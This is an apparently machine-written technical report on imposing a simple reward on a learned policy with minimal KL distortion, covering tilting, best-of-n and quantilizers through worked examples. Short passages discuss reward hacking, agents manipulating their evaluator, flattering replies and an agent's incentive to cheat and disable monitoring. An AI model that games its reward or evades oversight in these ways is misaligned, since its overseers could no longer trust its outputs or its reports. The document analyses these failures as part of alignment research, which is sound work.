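# Imposing a simple reward on a complex learned policy with minimal distortion

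## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Imposing a simple reward on a complex learned policy is a problem in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. A designer has an agent that learned its behaviour from a large body of data, and wants to change that behaviour in a way that can be stated briefly, while altering as little else as possible. Companies that build chat assistants routinely face this problem when they take a language model that has learned to continue text of every kind and train it further to answer helpfully and avoid insults while keeping its fluency and range.

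In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) studied a smaller case with the same parts. They trained a neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs until it could predict each note from the notes before it. Such a network can also compose by repeatedly picking a note and adding it to the melody. The results were mostly dull. About 63% of the notes fell in some stretch of excessive repetition, and fewer than 1% of the melodies opened on the tonic, the home note of the key. Guided by a textbook on melodic composition, the researchers wrote a short list of rules, which included staying in key, opening on the tonic, resolving large leaps, playing a motif and repeating it, and not repeating the same note too often. They considered the list incomplete because a tune can follow every rule and still be poor. The network therefore had to keep what it had learned from the songs about whatever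 else makes a melody sound like a melody.

### Policy, reward and specification

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. For the melody network, the history is the notes already played, and there are 38 possible actions at each step. For a language model, the history is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a whole melody or text, so a policy is also a distribution over complete outputs. The starting policy is the policy before the designer intervenes; papers also call it the reference, base or prior policy.

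The specification is the designer's short statement of wanted behaviour. Training requires numbers, so a function called the reward model turns the specification into a number, the reward, for each action or output. Jaques and colleagues wrote their reward model by hand. It subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note and added only 3 points, at the end of a melody, for a highest or lowest note that occurred just once. The rules don't include these weights, so the designer has to choose them even when translating the rules faithfully.

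When nobody can write the reward function down, developers learn it from human judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network learns to predict which of the two a person would prefer. Both hand-designed and learned rewards can be wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) discusses hand-designed rewards for recommender systems, some of which made users' experience worse, and learned rewards for language assistants. It concludes that rewards for complex tasks are nearly always wrong in some way. The reward that training optimises is therefore called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which would express what the designer wants.

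Specifications come as hard rules, target rates and scores. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, illustrate the first two with a language model that must always write about sport and must mention a female character in half of its texts. They give each property a feature, equal to 1 when a text has the property and 0 otherwise, and fix the feature's average over everything the model writes at 1.0 for sport and 0.5 for female characters. A hard rule is then a target rate of 100%. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) uses the same scheme for ten test tasks, six with hard rules, two with rates and two with a mixture. A score, such as a predicted human preference or the summed points for a melody, has no target value, and higher is better.

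A rate, such as the share of texts with a female character, is a property of the whole policy, so no single text can meet or break it. This makes a rate hard to set with ordinary reward training, which judges outputs one at a time. If each text with a female character earns a point, the policy with the highest average reward includes a female character in every text. If such texts earn nothing extra, a share of 50% scores no better than 5%. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that maximising rewards for individual outputs cannot enforce a condition on the whole collection.

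### What is simple and what is complex

In Leike and colleagues' approach, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. This split relies on their assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is no easier than giving it unless the user also asks for an explanation. When the assumption holds, people don't need to demonstrate the task or comment on every step, and developers can check separately whether the reward model matches the user's intentions and whether the policy matches the reward model.

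The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that appears in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject. But they had in mind a reward that defines the whole task. Here, a "simple" reward is one with a short specification that leaves most of the agent's behavior open. For example, the rule "open on the tonic" takes a few bits to state and doesn't restrict any later note. The learned policy is complex because it supplies the rest of the behavior.

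A reward function may be easier to learn than a policy even when the reward network is no smaller than the policy network. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy, often the same network with a different last layer. In their maze example, learning the reward only requires seeing some runs that reach the exit without crossing a wall and knowing that people prefer these to anything else, whereas learning the policy requires knowing the right direction at every cell.

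Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation. A policy wrote several summaries of a text, and a reward model chose the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no visible gain. The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

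### What maximising the reward throws away

Training a learned policy only to maximize average reward, the obvious way to impose a specification, ruins the policy by removing its variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why. Suppose that three melodies score 10, 9 and 9. A policy that plays them equally often averages 9.33. Any probability on the second or third melody keeps the average below 10, so the optimal policy plays only the first. A better reward does not help, because the argument holds even if the scores are perfect. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants one summary of one document may care only about the best output, but they argue that even then a spread of possible answers carries information about how sure the model is.

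The problem takes a different form when the rule is hard. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Every policy that produces only passing outputs earns the maximum reward, and there are infinitely many such policies whenever two or more outputs pass. One of them repeats a single acceptable melody forever, while another keeps all the variety of the starting policy among the melodies that pass. Both earn the same reward, so the objective does not favour the second.

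In both cases, training may begin from the starting policy, but the quantity it maximises has no term that penalises departing from that policy. When Jaques and colleagues trained a melody network on the rules alone, the original network assigned the resulting notes about the same probability as notes picked at random.

The usual remedy is to train the policy to maximise its average reward minus β times its distance from the starting policy, where the designer sets β. If distance is measured by the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy, the exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one.

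### Distortion and residual

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an output of the new policy, ask how many times likelier it has become than under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over everything that the new policy produces:

KL(new ‖ start) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / start(y) )

Suppose that half of the starting policy's melodies follow some rule, and that the new policy raises the share to 90% without changing the relative probabilities among melodies that follow the rule or among those that break it. The divergence then depends only on the two policies' shares, and equals 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over the starting policy's outputs instead gives 0.51 nats, and this figure becomes infinite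 if the new policy never breaks the rule.

In this report, a deviation is a particular difference in behaviour between the new policy and the starting policy. Distortion is the total size of the deviations, measured by KL divergence unless another measure is named. The residual, which does not count as a deviation, is the part of the specification that the new policy still fails to meet. For a hard rule, the residual is the share of outputs that break the rule. For a target rate, it is the difference between the achieved rate and the target. A score has no natural zero, so its residual is the shortfall from whatever level the designer chooses.

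For the rule that half the melodies already obey, the two quantities run against each other:

| Melodies that obey the rule | Residual | Smallest possible distortion (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 |

Dymetman proves that raising compliance above the starting rate always requires more divergence, up to a maximum equal to minus the logarithm of the starting rate. A short rule can therefore require a large divergence. The melody network opened on the tonic in 0.9% of its tunes, so full compliance with that rule alone requires a divergence of at least 4.7 nats.

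These figures are minimums, and a policy can easily exceed them. If the new policy always plays the same rule-following melody, and that melody had a probability of one in a million under the original policy, the residual is zero and the distortion is 13.8 nats instead of 0.69. The designer could remove most of this distortion without the policy ever breaking the rule. Following the rule and limiting distortion conflict only once the distortion is as low as it can be for a given residual.

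Korbak and colleagues observe that beyond that point, staying close to the original policy almost always means giving up some reward. Jaques and colleagues compared three training methods, and the one that stayed closest to the song data also scored slightly lower on the rules. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty preserved the diversity of a model's outputs but somewhat reduced training accuracy, and that the penalty can hinder learning when the starting policy is weak. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes penalising only changes in the distribution of correct responses, so that the policy could move away from wrong ones without penalty.

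The penalty weight β sets the balance between reward and distortion, but its value is hard to interpret. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% compliance requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting policy passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. He considers it more meaningful to fix the target rate than β.

A residual can also be unintended. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target policy from trying to train a network to match it, and either step can fail. For this reason, Khalifa and colleagues report three measurements for each trained model: how often the wanted feature occurs, how far the model has moved from the original, and how far it still is from the ideal solution.

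Papers that borrow from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, use "distortion" differently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average utility, or user satisfaction, that any policy could achieve with the average that a training method delivers. If the best is 0.8 and the method delivers 0.4, the ratio is 2; the method's distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible populations of users. The comparison includes only policies within a set KL divergence of the starting policy, so the definition also limits the change in behaviour, but the distortion itself measures the loss to users.

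### Three questions

In these terms, the subject divides into three questions. One is how to meet a specification with the least distortion, and how much a small distortion protects against a wrong reward.

Another problem is how to keep the remaining deviations from manipulating the evaluator, meaning the person, model or program whose judgement produces the reward. An agent can sometimes earn reward by changing what the evaluator believes, prefers or records, without doing the task any better. Leike and colleagues list a related danger, that an agent may have an incentive to cheat when unsupervised and to disable its monitoring. KL divergence offers no direct defence, because it measures how much probability has moved, not what the outputs do. If the share of flattering replies from an assistant rises from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the distortion is 0.004 nats, and the same rise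 from 1% to 2% in replies about the weather would also give 0.004 nats.

Fitting a reward to an agent differs from discovering a goal in it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) covers one form of goal inference, finding the reward function that observed behaviour optimises. The designer of the melody generator instead took rules from a textbook and used them to reward a network that had already learned to predict notes. Closer adherence to the rules after training is evidence that the reward changed the network's behaviour. Showing that the network now has the rules as a goal, in any sense that would predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, would take separate evidence.

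## Theory: the smallest change that meets a specification

Suppose an assistant has four replies to a question. It gives reply A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30, C with 0.15 and D with 0.05. B, C and D cite a source, and A does not. The starting policy therefore cites a source half the time, and the designer wants it to do so 80% of the time. Every policy that meets this specification gives A a probability of 0.20, but it can divide the other 0.80 among B, C and D in any way. The least-change problem is to find, among all the policies that meet the specification, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

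The problem is older than language models. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few averages of an unknown distribution should choose, from the distributions that fit them, the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the most spread-out. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this is the special case where the starting policy is uniform, because minimising divergence from a uniform distribution maximises entropy. The mathematician Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry of the general problem in 1975. Khalifa and colleagues apply to text a theorem from his later work with Paul Shields. In the 2000s and early 2010s Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and others applied the same idea to sequences of actions, under the name KL control.

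### Deriving the solution

Let φ(y) equal 1 if reply y cites a source and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to minimise Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / start(y) ) while keeping Σ new(y)φ(y) at 0.80 and Σ new(y) at 1. Lagrange's method attaches an unknown multiplier to each condition, here λ for the rule and ν for the total, and looks for the point where the combined expression is flat:

Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / start(y) ) − λ( Σ new(y)φ(y) − 0.80 ) − ν( Σ new(y) − 1 )

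Differentiating with respect to the probability of one reply and setting the result to zero gives ln( new(y) / start(y) ) + 1 − λφ(y) − ν = 0. Solving for the new probability gives

new(y) = start(y) · e^(λφ(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The divergence is strictly convex in the new policy and the conditions are linear, so this flat point is the only minimum. Multiplying by an exponential and rescaling in this way is called tilting. With several rules, the exponent is the sum of each rule's feature times its own multiplier.

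The value of λ follows from the target. Tilting multiplies the odds of compliance by e^λ, and the odds have to rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so λ = ln 4, or about 1.386. The four weights become 0.50, 1.20, 0.60 and 0.20, which add up to 2.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 0.20, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The cost is 0.2 · ln 0.4 + 0.8 · ln 1.6 = 0.193 nats. A policy that meets the same target by giving all the added probability to D costs more than twice as much:

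| Policy | A | B | C | D | Compliance | Distortion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 50% | 0 |
| Least change | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.193 |
| All added probability to D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.498 |
| Least change, full compliance | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.693 |

The multiplier is also the rate at which divergence from the original policy grows as the required compliance rises. At 80% compliance, one more percentage point adds about 0.01 × ln 4, or 0.014 nats. The first point above 50% adds almost nothing, and the rate increases without limit as compliance nears 100%.

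Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs that the rule scores equally, so B, C and D keep their 6:3:1 ratio. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, can change such ratios. Its optimal policy is also a tilt of the starting policy, but the exponent measures how much more likely the sample answer makes each output. Outputs that resemble common answers gain more than equally correct but unusual ones, so a 6:1 ratio can widen.

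A tilt also cannot make new outputs possible, because an output with probability zero under the starting policy still has probability zero after multiplication, however high its reward. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes this as a drawback of the KL penalty, which makes training stable but limits exploration to what the starting policy already does.

### The Pythagorean identity

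Csiszár's geometry gives a second proof that needs no calculus. Take any policy c that meets the target, and write p for the tilted one. Then

KL(c ‖ start) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ start)

This follows from splitting ln( c/start ) into ln( c/p ) + ln( p/start ) and averaging over the outputs of c. The first term averages to KL(c ‖ p). The second term equals λφ(y) − ln Z, so its average depends on c only through the compliance rate. Since c and p both comply 80% of the time, the second term has the same average under c as under p, which is KL(p ‖ start).

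For the policy that gives all the added probability to D, KL(c ‖ p) is 0.45 · ln 0.625 + 0.35 · ln 4.375, or 0.305 nats. Adding the 0.193 nats of the least change gives the 0.498 in the table. The identity has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with divergence in place of squared length and the tilted policy at the foot of the perpendicular from the starting policy to the set of compliant policies. It also divides any compliant policy's divergence from the starting policy into a part that the specification makes unavoidable, 0.193 nats in this example, and a part that compliance doesn't require, the other 0.305.

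Khalifa and colleagues use the identity to show that a designer can add conditions later without starting again. Suppose the designer has reached 80% and then decides that D should also appear 20% of the time. The smallest further change gives a policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, 0.074 nats from the tilted policy. Imposing both conditions on the starting policy at once gives the same probabilities. The total change from the starting policy is 0.267 nats, which is 0.193 plus 0.074.

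### Hard rules and penalties

If the designer wants 100% of replies to cite a source, no finite λ is large enough. As λ grows without bound, the probability of A approaches zero and the other replies' probabilities scale up to sum to one. This limit is the original distribution conditioned on the reply citing a source. Each compliant reply becomes 1/0.5 = 2 times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original policy is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats, the maximum that Dymetman proved. Khalifa and colleagues derive the conditioned form for any set of hard rules, and it needs no multipliers.

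Developers use the penalty weighted by β more often than a target, and the solution is again a tilt, with exponent r(y)/β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. If a citing reply earns one point, β = 1/ln 4, or 0.721, produces exactly the 80% policy. Designers can also maximise reward within a fixed limit on divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that this leads to the same family of policies, and here a limit of 0.193 nats gives the 80% policy.

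With any β above zero, reply A keeps some probability, about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Conditioning gives the limiting policy as β approaches zero, but at exactly zero that policy scores no better than one that only ever gives reply D, so a designer who wants both the hard rule and the smallest change has to state both requirements.

### The reading as Bayesian updating

Tilting has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Only the ratio of the factors matters, so the example's factors of 1 and 4 can be replaced by the probabilities 1/4 and 1. The update is then the one a reasoner would make after seeing a signal that always accompanies a citing reply and accompanies reply A one time in four.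 Multiplying the starting probabilities by these likelihoods gives 0.125, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 0.625, gives the tilted policy again.

The designer can use the same numbers to sample from the tilted policy without training. The designer draws replies from the starting policy, keeps every reply that cites a source, and keeps A one time in four. On average, this keeps 62.5% of draws, so each accepted reply takes 1.6 draws. For a hard rule, the designer discards every reply that breaks it.

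Korbak and colleagues also show that penalised reward training is variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior distribution by the nearest distribution that a model can represent. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy's shortfall from the best possible penalised reward exactly equals β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. At β = 0.721, the tilted policy scores 0.661 and the policy that favours D scores 0.441. The difference of 0.220 is 0.721 times the 0.305 nats of waste found above. The starting policy scores 0.50, so at this β it is better to leave the policy unchanged than to meet the specification by favouring D.

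On this reading, the penalty keeps training stable and also makes the optimum an update of what the model already learned. Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models, since the target distribution is what matters and other methods can also approximate it.

The argument is only as good as the prior. The 6:3:1 ratio of B, C and D is worth preserving only if it reflects something useful, such as which phrasing readers find natural. If it reflects accidents of the training data, the update preserves those accidents. The designer also has to choose how strong the "evidence" is, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine β. Someone who values variety for its own sake could reward it directly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried this on a task of finding paths through a graph, where several routes were correct.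 Training with a KL penalty produced relatively few kinds of route, and adding a reward for differing from the other attempts produced clearly more. A specific reward looks like the better tool when the designer can say what kind of variety is wanted. The penalty is useful when the designer can't list what is worth keeping, which is usually the case for a policy much richer than its specification.

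### Why reward alone collapses onto a few outputs

In an idealised form of training, each small step multiplies every output's probability by an exponential of its reward. After t units of training, the policy is the starting policy tilted with λ = t. Training without a penalty therefore passes through the least-change policies without stopping at any of them.

That would be harmless for a yes-or-no rule, since B, C and D would keep their ratio while A faded out, but it does harm with a graded score. Suppose D scores 1.1 and B and C score 1. B starts out six times as likely as D, but the logarithm of their ratio shifts by 0.1 in D's favour per unit of training. After 100 units, D is about 3,700 times as likely as B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this steady drift under idealised learning dynamics and argues that the general cause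 of collapse is the objective itself, not poor exploration, as is commonly thought.

Half of the KL penalty is not enough to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single output. The simplest method that Jaques and colleagues tried on their melody network added the starting policy's log-probability to the reward but did not subtract the new policy's own. The missing term rewards spreading probability across outputs, and without it the optimal policy is deterministic. In the four-reply example, with β at 0.721, that policy would always give B, the most likely reply that cites a source, and its KL divergence from the starting policy would be 1.20 nats.

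Even the full penalty protects variety only if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of the best option under the tilted policy. For D, which starts at 5% and scores 0.1 more than its nearest rival, the bound exceeds 99% once β falls to about 0.013, so the optimal policy almost always gives that one reply. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that weak penalties and equal rewards for all correct answers, both common in practice, tend to produce concentrated target distributions. Equal rewards preserve the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers, so a correct answer that starts out a thousand times likelier than another stays that much likelier.

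*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* remedies the collapse by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Under the citation rule, B, C and D would each have a probability of one third. This is more varied than conditioning, but it diverges from the starting policy by 0.934 nats instead of 0.693, because it discards that policy's preferences among the replies that comply. A designer who wants to preserve the learned policy, rather than variety, needs the tilt.

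### Sequences of actions

The agent generates a melody or a text one step at a time, so it needs a probability for each step. Suppose A and B open with the word "It", and C and D open with "According". The starting policy opens with "It" with probability 0.8, and then continues to A with probability 0.625 or to B with probability 0.375. After "According", it continues to C with probability 0.75 or to D with probability 0.25.

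The solution works backwards from the end, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Write s for the text so far, a for the next action, s′ for the text after it, Q for the value of an action and V for the value of a position:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β · ln Σ start(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/β)

new(a | s) = start(a | s) · e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the value of the best action. The soft version sets V to a kind of average of the action values under the starting policy, one that gives more weight to higher values. V approaches the maximum as β shrinks and the plain average as β grows.

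With β = 0.721, "According" has a value of 1, since every continuation cites a source. "It" has a value of 0.54, between the average reward of 0.375 and the maximum of 1. Tilting the first word by these values moves "It" from 80% to 68% and "According" from 20% to 32%. "According" earns no reward itself, but it becomes more likely because the text that follows it tends to earn one. After "It", B rises from 37.5% to 70.6%, while the probabilities after "According" don't change. Multiplying the first-word and continuation probabilities gives 0.20, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, the same policy as before.

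Researchers in KL control reached these equations by studying how to control physical systems. In Todorov's version, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes it, the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Without a penalty on this choice, it would put all the probability on the best state, so it is penalized by the KL divergence from the passive dynamics, meaning what the system would do if left alone. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes that researchers sometimes interpret this penalty as energy. The formulation was attractive because it made computation easier. When written in terms of e^(V/β), which control theorists call the desirability of a state, the equation for V contains only sums and products with known numbers. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for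 Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) explains that this linear equation can be solved as an eigenvector problem, which is a routine calculation. Rawlik's method used the agent's own policy from the previous round of training as the starting policy. Jaques and colleagues kept the mathematics but held the starting policy fixed at the network trained on songs.

#### When the environment is random

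In a melody, the notes played so far and the next note determine the next state. But a robot's wheels may slip, and an assistant can't choose what the user types next, so their actions don't fully determine the next state. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for this case. The value of an action becomes its reward plus the average of V over the possible next states, with the average outside the logarithm.

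The placement of the average matters. Suppose that an agent picks with equal probability between a safe action worth 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss. Both actions have a value of 0.5, so the optimal policy stays at 50–50. Tilting whole histories as if they were texts would give a different answer. At β = 0.721, histories in which the gamble wins would gain the most probability, the gamble's share would rise to 56%, and the gamble would appear to win 80% of the time. No policy can produce that distribution, because the agent doesn't control the coin. An agent that copied the distribution's action probabilities would gamble more often for no gain in average reward. Todorov's formulation avoids this problem by assuming that the controller can choose the next-state probabilities, which in this example include the coin's odds.

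Randomness also limits which specifications the agent can meet. Here, no amount of distortion would let it meet a rule that it should win 80% of its gambles.

### The direction of the divergence

The literature on training language models usually calls KL(new ‖ start), the measure used so far, "reverse KL" and KL(start ‖ new) "forward KL". According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL penalises the new policy for producing outputs that the starting policy would rarely produce, while forward KL penalises it for neglecting outputs that the starting policy does produce.

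When the specification is a target rate for one yes-or-no feature, minimizing forward or reverse KL divergence gives the same policy. Only the measured change differs, at 0.193 nats for reverse KL and 0.223 for forward KL. Eliminating a behaviour completely makes forward KL infinite, so a designer who wants to do that can't use forward KL to limit the change.

For scores, the two penalties have different solutions. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum under a forward penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by β/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant larger than any reward. If two outputs start at 50% each, one scores ten points lower than the other, and β = 1, the reverse penalty leaves the worse output with a probability of 0.005%, while the forward penalty leaves it with 4.8%. That higher probability is a safeguard if the low score was a mistake, but a serious defect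 if the output is an insult.

The direction of the divergence also matters when a network has to be fitted to the tilted policy, which it usually can't match exactly. If a network only ever gives reply B, its divergence from the tilted policy is −ln 0.48, or 0.73 nats, when averaged over the network's outputs. When averaged over the tilted policy's outputs, the divergence is infinite, because the network never gives A, C or D. Only fitting in the first direction therefore allows the network to miss outputs. Penalised reward training fits in this direction because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, the calculation requires samples only from the network in training. The second direction requires an average over the tilted policy's outputs, which nobody can sample directly, though Khalifa and colleagues found a way to approximate that average by reweighting samples.

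*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the choice between reverse and forward KL penalties also determines the target that training aims for, and that either penalty can lead to a concentrated target. The usual summary, that reverse KL concentrates on one peak and forward KL covers them all, is therefore too simple. There is still little experimental evidence on the choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that the reverse penalty worked better for teaching a small language model mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept more randomness than was useful for the task.

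### Best-of-n sampling

A designer can also approximate the tilted policy without changing the model. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest reward. With the citation rule, the returned output complies unless all n draws are A, so compliance is 75% with two draws and 87.5% with three. If the designer breaks ties at random, B, C and D keep their 6:3:1 ratio, and each of these policies is exactly the smallest change that achieves its compliance rate. Using two draws for 60% of questions and three for the rest reproduces the 80% policy.

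With a graded score the match is no longer exact. Let F(y) be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than y. When ties are negligible, best-of-n makes each output n · F(y)^(n−1) times likelier, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows. Only the rank of an output counts, so a reply that narrowly beats its rivals gains as much as one that beats them by a mile. Equivalently, best-of-n is a tilt in which ln F(y) takes the place of the reward. The distortion follows directly. The average of ln F(y) over the returned outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is

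ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for four draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Distortion grows only with the logarithm of n, and its upper bound is known before the model runs.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as an exact value. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, which is the citation rule with B, C and D merged. There, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.46 nats for four draws and cannot exceed 0.693 for any number of draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is a good description of long texts but not of one-word answers. The paper also shows that the best of n draws can beat a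 fresh draw from the starting policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four draws.

Plain best-of-n gives coarse control because n is a whole number and the method uses only the ranking of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs where plain best-of-n stays visibly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50. The soft version draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r(y)/β). As n grows, its distribution converges to the tilted policy, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the citation rule at β = 0.721, the paper's bound is 0.56/n, so the remaining divergence is below 0.006 nats with 100 draws. *ExpBoN* (2026) proposes a variant that adds random noise and proves that its reward approaches the tilted policy's exponentially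 fast in n.

All of these methods require extra computation for every reply, whereas training requires it once. They need the most when good outputs are rare, since finding an output of probability one in a million takes about a million draws. Longer texts make this worse. If a reward adds up over many steps, the total for a whole text is seldom far from its average, so few of the n drafts will score much higher than the rest. Choosing among short blocks as the text is generated is more efficient, and Beirami and colleagues report that it achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with n about ten times smaller.

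## Theory: what staying close guarantees when the reward is wrong

The tilted policy earns the most proxy reward possible for its distortion, but the proxy can differ from what the designer wants. If the citation rule also counts invented sources, tilting towards replies with citations makes invented sources more common too. A designer who suspects such errors can keep the policy close to the original, and several theorems quantify how much protection this gives.

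### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe to maximise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward, even if the proxy leaves things out.

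The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because any plan that earns more of this reward cleans at least as many rooms.

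Allowing the robot to act at random makes the second reward hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them scores every policy the same. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, so each reward has a single direction of steepest improvement. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

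The theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. Examples are the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score and the set of policies that are almost deterministic. The policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy also form such a set if the starting policy gives every action some probability. Staying close therefore can't make a flawed proxy rank policies correctly and can only limit the harm from a wrong ranking.

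Skalse and colleagues say that the definition may be too strict. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find either policy. The definition also counts policies that are better than the proxy suggests, such as their example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, which nobody needs to guard against. Unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of distinct policies. This result doesn't cover language models, which sample their words and so have a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or find an alternative to maximising rewards.

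### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the optimisation with a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems, extends them and tests the method.

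To build a quantilizer, the designer ranks the actions by proxy reward and works down from the top until their probabilities under the starting policy add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The agent then samples from this group in proportion to the counted probabilities. With q = 1 the agent copies the starting policy, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the starting policy might take. For the citation rule, q = 0.5 gives the same policy as conditioning on a citation.

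Scaling a group of total probability q up to 1 divides each probability by q. The last action gets no more than this, and the excluded actions get nothing, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

new(a) ≤ start(a)/q

A bound on hidden harm follows in one line. Let c(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of action a, assume that c is never negative, and suppose that its average under the starting policy is at most k. Then

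Σ new(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (start(a)/q)c(a) ≤ k/q

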